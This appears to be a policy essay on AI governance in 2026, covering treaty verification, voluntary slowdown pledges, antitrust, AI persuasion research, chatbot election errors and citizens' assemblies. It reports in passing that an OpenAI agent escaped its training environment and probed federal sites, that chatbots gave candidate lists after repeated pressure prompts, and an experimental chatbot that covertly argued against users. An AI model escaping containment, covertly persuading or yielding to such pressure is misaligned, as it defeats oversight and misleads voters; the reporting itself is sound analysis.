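Chips still matter, because researchers need them to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour and on computing power raised to an exponent of 0.45. With the same labour, a 90 percent cut in research computing would slow progress to about 35 percent of its previous rate. A treaty that limits research as well as large training runs could therefore keep its thresholds useful for longer, although algorithms already published would remain available.

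Governments could instead limit what models can do. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that this measure does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which raises the problem of secrecy again.

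### Tests that could settle the dispute

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they left it unratified, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988 their scientists visited each other's test sites and measured an explosion at each one to compare their instruments. The two governments ratified the treaty two years later. AI needs similar experiments, and most could begin before anyone negotiates a treaty.

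The first experiment should repeat the power-cable test on thousands of chips doing real work, while a separate team tries to hide a training run among them. If the sensors miss the run, or raise so many false alarms that inspectors ignore them, a treaty would have to rely on switching chips off. A government could also hide a 10,000-chip site in its own country and ask an ally's analysts to find it. If the analysts need a year, a rival that could catch up in six months could do so before being caught.

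American and Chinese engineers could test whether inspection can protect secrets by rerunning the training of an already public model on a cluster both sides have vetted. One team would plant fake secrets in the data, and another would try to extract them. If the second team succeeded, neither government should let the other's inspectors use that inspection method on its best models.

Governments also need to practise their response. Officials could simulate an alarm and time how long they take to agree that it is real, decide what to do and restart a paused programme. In Gan's main example, each month of delay in restarting shortens cooperation by about four months.

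## Do voluntary promises restrain firms and states?

Treaties with inspectors are years away at best, so in 2026 most restraint on frontier AI comes from promises that nobody can enforce. Companies and governments keep only some of these promises. They are more likely to keep one if it requires little sacrifice and commits them to a specific act, and if outsiders can see whether they did it.

### Codes of ethics

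Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested one of the weakest kinds of commitment, a professional code of ethics, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the newly updated code of the ACM, a professional association for computing, and did not show it to the rest. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

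The study could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were the same size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more in the answers to a yes-or-no question. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and participants had no job or bonus at stake.

A doctor who breaks a medical code can lose the right to practise, whereas the ACM can only expel a member, and a developer doesn't need to be a member to write software. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on the text of a code alone, but it provides little evidence about codes that come with training and discipline.

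### Earlier promises by AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, such as letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

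A company with excellent security would also score zero if it never mentioned it publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The low scores mainly show that outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept their promises.

The promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. By late 2025, twelve had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored these twelve against 65 criteria, with results from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every rival would have scored only 52 percent. Most of the frameworks did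 not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development, which was the most important part of the promise.

Firms can be late in keeping even their promises to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a first safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was meeting them.

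Companies have generally been better at publishing documents than at committing to stop. Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop but withdrew it in February 2026, citing its competitors.

California's frontier AI law makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must follow its published safety framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also tiny for a company that spends billions on training.

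### The slowdown of autumn 2026

#### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of a leading AI company asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

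Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but that did not commit his company to anything.

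The US government wanted AI companies to be audited but did not want them to slow down. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

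China had reasons to distrust Amodei's plan. Its second step is an agreement among democracies, and Chinese officials and state media object to such "small circles". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the third step as cooperating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He had also written in September that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would make the race safer without giving China a better chance of winning it.

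#### What they did

OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later gave a different reason, that an agent had escaped from its isolated training environment. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that condition is met.

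Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

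The delay was short, but it set the company back against its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. But outsiders can't check that the pretraining run would otherwise have started in November, and large projects often slip for ordinary reasons.

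*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The company wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The difference is a fair measure of how much competition restrains a company that wants to slow down.

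| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Embedded evaluators; no return to training without more safeguards |
| Proposed for everyone | A law with mandatory testing and speed limits | Shared limits on capability |
| Did | Began working with evaluators; delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; moved more than 100 staff | Paused training in September; published data on its models' progress |
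| Built or released meanwhile | Released Fable 5.2; built a stronger model that it has kept internal | Released GPT-6.2 Astra; built a newer model that it has not released |

The last row comes partly from the companies' own charts. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that Anthropic's data include unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November, which suggests that its September pause lasted weeks rather than months. The companies kept making progress, though perhaps more slowly than they would have otherwise.

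Critics think Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own practices are still far from good enough.

#### OpenAI's proposal for limits

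On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

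They backed Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text. Engineers call the raw figure pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses and offering to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

First, loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

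The second drawback is that a company can change its loss by arranging its training differently or reformatting the test. The third is that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can tell which of two companies is improving faster but not which is ahead. A common limit would require an independent body to run the same tests on every company's models. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

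### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Companies could slow down much more if they did it together, but in the United States that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had good effects. Three AI companies that agree to hold back better models for six months look a lot like three steelmakers that agree to shut down furnaces. Safety is a poor defence, as an association of engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Private plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

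A company may still slow down on its own, or even copy a rival's announced delay, because the law requires proof of an agreement. Public statements can make it hard to tell independent action from an agreement. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

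Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the consumers who sued say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, a right that American law protects. They will probably struggle to win, because they must show both an agreement and a loss, and Anthropic and OpenAI released better models that autumn.

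Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration means building barriers to keep competitors out. Companies have even fewer options in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin, and it informally protects standards that competitors write together only if they concern sustainability.

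The fear of a cartel is reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had used technical talks about cleaning diesel exhaust to agree not to clean it better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies could similarly agree on weak safeguards and call them an industry standard.

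A joint delay can also be profitable. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model, mainly to stop customers from moving to the other two. If all three wait a year, none loses customers to the others and each keeps its $5 billion for another year, while the public pays the same price for older AI. The companies would gain from the delay even if they did no extra safety work.

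Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against this, since the company slowed down without the exemption.

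Companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for all the joint safety work they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more of this work than the debate suggests. For example, under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials attend the meetings, the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and the agreement expires after five years at most. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

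An agreement to slow AI could meet both concerns under similar conditions:

- It covers tests, incidents, safeguards and the timing of dangerous training, but never prices, wages or customers.
- An independent body, not the companies, decides when a slowdown starts and ends.
- Officials attend the meetings and publish the minutes, apart from security details.
- Small competitors can join, and a company too small to train a dangerous model doesn't have to slow down.
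- The protection expires on a fixed date, and companies lose it if they stop doing the safety work that justified it.

All these conditions require a willing government. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so he is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to slow down. A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

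### Hacking and landmines

Governments also make promises that nobody can enforce. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure by hacking it in breach of international law. In December the UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow the norms. The same week, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

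The norms' wording also left gaps. In 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict, which China denied. A government that only prepared to damage networks could still claim to respect the norm against damaging them.

A more specific promise may have worked better for a while. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups fell sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

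The landmine ban of 1997 has a better record. It is legally binding, but it has no court or inspectors of its own that can punish a government. Its members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Mines and other abandoned explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013, though the number has since risen. The treaty can't be credited with all of this progress, because the countries that joined were often those that needed mines least.

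Compliance was easier with the landmine ban. Most members could give up mines without losing much military strength, while hacking is cheap, useful and easy to deny. Destroying a stockpile is also visible, and the treaty gives each member four years to do it and requires yearly progress reports. Campaigners check those reports and publish their own annual survey. Nobody does the same for secret hacking, and governments can spend months arguing about who was responsible for an attack.

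The mine ban weakened after Russia laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines too, and left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had to give six months' notice, so their neighbours knew in advance, whereas a government can stop respecting a cyber norm without telling anyone.

Outsiders can see whether a company keeps a promise about releasing a model or publishing a test, so these promises resemble the landmine ban. Promises about how a company uses an unreleased model are harder to check and closer to cyber norms. Unfortunately, the promises that would slow AI the most, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, are mostly about unreleased models.

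### How to tell whether a promise binds

Anthropic's next training run will be an early test of whether its promise set a real condition or only postponed the run. The condition was real if outside evaluators confirm, before the run begins, that the company has reached a stated standard of security and alignment, but not if the run begins in January without such a finding.

Other signs would show whether the companies are restraining themselves:

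- **A rival's release.** A company keeps its waiting period even when a competitor has just released a better model. Keeping it in a quiet month proves much less.
- **Computing power.** Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. It expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. If the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable stays the same, the slowdown is probably small.
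- **Bad news.** Evaluators publish a finding that embarrasses the company. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Evaluators need at least the same right to report that a company broke a promise, even if they can't publish the details.
- **Revisions.** A company that changes a promise announces it well before the promise would have stopped it from doing something. A change made days before a major release suggests that the promise never restrained it.
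- **Penalties.** Breaking the promise costs money. Anthropic has been a public company since 19 November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors could sue if it misled them about a delay. A customer could also write the promise into a contract.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing offers a similar test for governments. A government loses almost nothing by reporting an attack by criminals. But if either one promptly reports an accident that exposes a weakness in its own most advanced AI, before the other discovers it, the promise is changing that government's behavior.

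## Can citizens influence AI policy, and can elections withstand AI?

Voters can punish a government that breaks its promises about AI, but only if elections still reflect what voters want. Chatbots could weaken elections by talking people into voting differently or by giving them wrong information. Researchers have shown in experiments that AI can change opinions, but nobody has shown that it has changed the result of an election.

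### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. On average, their final opinions were about 9 points closer to the model's side than those of people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up on one model, GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

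Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

A campaign doesn't need a frontier model to persuade people with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. Rules that require testing only from the largest developers would not cover such a system.

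The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When the best-performing version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all the most effective methods would move opinions by about 16 points and get nearly 30 percent of its claims wrong. The false claims were probably a side effect, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

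*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots supported real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland in 2025. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that could use facts and tailor their arguments.

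| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in the share who said they would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

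These effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. In Canada, a conversation with a chatbot that could use facts raised support for Poilievre by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when the chatbot had to avoid them. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts.

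AI can also beat professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when it had to match their message length and writing speed. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information in the same time, so limits on the speed and length of automated political messages might work better than a ban on personal targeting.

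### Did AI change an election?

A chatbot can only change the votes of people who talk to it. Suppose a state has 3 million voters and a campaign gets 2 percent of them to talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot makes each of them 3 percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate, the campaign gains 1,800 votes. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, it gains 600, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

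A popular general-purpose chatbot could reach many more people. A US poll from September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If a chatbot with a hidden bias moved 21 percent of the same 3 million voters by 3 points, it would shift almost 19,000 votes.

The best evidence suggests that a hidden bias would have a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, but this had little effect on users' views. Velez thinks experiments like those in *Science* and *Nature* probably overstate the danger to democracy, because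 a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The eight-week experiment is more realistic than a nine-minute debate, though people may talk to chatbots about politics much more often just before an election.

There is also little sign that AI changed the results of the US midterms of November 2026. According to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won. But his victory doesn't prove that the deepfakes had no effect, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show its advertisements in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere.

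Fear of manipulation can damage an election even when nobody has measured how the manipulation affected votes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Voters who supported the winner of that round had reason to feel cheated, whether or not the campaign changed anyone's vote.

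AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 false stories in real news outlets. The Brennan Center, the policy institute where Ahmed works, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

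### Wrong answers about voting

Ordinary mistakes may be a more immediate problem than propaganda. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using questions from Google's most common search suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The errors in 5.9 percent of all the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

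About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained false or outdated information, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Thirty-two percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. These replies appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR.

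NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five refused at first. After two or three more prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative voter. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately sought that result and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That low rate is a good reason not to exaggerate the problem, though requests would probably rise as election day approached.

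*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found similar faults in a larger check of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT included a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The chatbots often relied on unreliable websites that appeared to have been written with AI.

These tests measured how often answers were wrong, but didn't measure how many people missed an election because of the errors. To find out, researchers could ask people who failed to vote what information they had used. Companies could already prevent many mistakes by directing users to the official state website whenever they ask about deadlines. Election officials could help by checking the answers, but many lack the money and expertise, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

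### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

The poll also asked what the government should treat as important. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competition with China. These results don't support the claim that the public demands an AI race.

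The questions a poll asks can change the impression it gives of public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, about four in five Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. About the same share preferred rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Supporters of primacy and supporters of regulation could each accurately cite one of these results, but only the question about rules mentioned a trade-off.

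Wording may also affect simple questions about behaviour. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, about twice the share who told AP-NORC they had used it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. "Election information" is broader and could include a polling station's opening hours. But the surveys had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by asking one random half of a sample whether the government should slow AI down, and the other half whether it should do so even if China does not.

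Elections are an imprecise way to express these views. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. A voter who wants a slowdown may have no candidate who supports one, or may care more about prices or health care.

Voters influenced one part of AI policy in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races, and that political funds favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any opinion on superintelligence, so the result is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

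### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly can give a more considered answer than a poll or an election, because its members study the subject before they vote. Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, to select members who match the population by age, sex, region and education. If 500 people volunteer for 100 places and too many of them have degrees, the second lottery gives volunteers without degrees a better chance.

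Members of citizens' assemblies are usually paid for their time. They hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained moderator. They then draft recommendations, vote on them and send a report to the government. Most assemblies only advise, so a minister or parliament decides what to do with the report.

Ireland has the best-known example. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends considering the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason. Many politicians thought this was too liberal for the country. In a referendum the following year, 66 percent of voters supported removing the ban from the constitution.

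#### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

In early 2024 Taiwanese social media was full of fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers asking for help. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to form a representative sample of the population. They met online for a day in March, in groups of about ten, with an automated moderator.

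Large majorities wanted platforms to take more responsibility for the content they carry. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that participants wanted advertisers to prove their identity and wanted platforms that ran an unsigned advertisement to compensate anyone it cheated.

Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law less than four months later. The law requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements, and can make them share liability for victims' losses if they don't. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, about $33,000, because some advertisements on Facebook did not properly identify who had paid for them.

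The assembly probably made it easier to pass strict rules, because the government could show that ordinary people supported them. Whether it caused the law is less clear, because fraud was already a national scandal and few politicians wanted to defend the advertisers.

#### Public rules for AI models

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model is trained to follow. They left out statements that divided participants, such as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

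About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each list and found the two models about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The company did not release that model. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

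OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, though it was closer to a survey than an assembly. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions, then checked their preferences against its written rules for its models. It adopted some changes based on the results and postponed or rejected others.

Also in 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. They invited members of the public in the United States and India to discuss the subject before answering questions about it. Participants considered how much an agent should do without asking and when a person should approve its actions. The organisers promised only that the results would inform the companies' work, so the companies had not committed to following them.

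In Japan, supporters of public input have entered parliament. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, using AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions for his programme, and finished fifth of 56 candidates. His movement became a party, Team Mirai, which won one seat in the upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, according to *Synthetic political actors*. Its legislators can propose laws, which no citizens' assembly on AI can do. But people who send suggestions to a party are self-selected, so they represent the public less well than a random sample.

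### Objections to citizens' assemblies

Assemblies are small, so chance can affect their results. With 100 randomly chosen members, the margin of error on a vote is about 10 percentage points, and with 450 it is still almost 5. Organisers can reduce this problem by running several assemblies on the same question. If three separate groups reach the same conclusion, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who refuse, for example by being more interested in politics, and a second lottery can't fully correct for that.

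Whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power over the result. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one. An organiser can also choose experts who favour one side. The findings on persuasion make this more worrying, since an assembly whose members prepared with a biased chatbot might reach a biased conclusion. A board with members from opposing camps could approve the question and the reading material, and the assembly could have the right to call its own witnesses.

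A government can also use an assembly to look democratic and then ignore its proposals. In 2019 France chose 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government later weakened or dropped many of them, and the citizens gave its response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. Requiring a government to reply within a fixed time would help, but guaranteeing a vote in parliament or a referendum would make the proposals much harder to ignore. Giving an assembly the final decision would create a different problem, because voters can't remove its members.

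Authoritarian states have no real equivalent to such assemblies, though China has held similar exercises locally. In 2005 the township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 possible building projects, and the local government built the ones they ranked highest. But Communist Party officials chose the subject and could ignore the answer, and they are very unlikely to allow such a debate on military AI. An American assembly that recommended a slowdown would not bind China, so it could make its advice conditional, for example by supporting a slowdown only if inspectors could confirm that China was slowing down too.

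### What real influence would look like

The strongest evidence that citizens can influence AI policy would be a government or company changing an announced decision because the public disagreed. Taiwan's fraud law is weaker evidence because the government wanted to act anyway. Anthropic's disability principle is also weaker evidence, since the company gave up very little by accepting it.

A better test would be to ask an assembly how fast frontier AI should develop and what risks would justify a pause. Before the assembly met, Congress would promise to vote on its main recommendations within, say, six months. If Congress rejected them, each member would at least have a public vote to defend at the next election.

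AI companies could similarly name in advance a decision that a random sample of the public would make, such as how long to test a model before release. If a company then delayed a profitable model because of that decision, it would have given the public real power.

The new Congress takes office in January 2027. If it passes a law on testing frontier models despite opposition from the White House and the industry's political funds, and members cite their voters as the reason, that would be good evidence that elections can influence AI policy. If it only restricts data centres, voters will have changed where companies build AI without making them build it more carefully.
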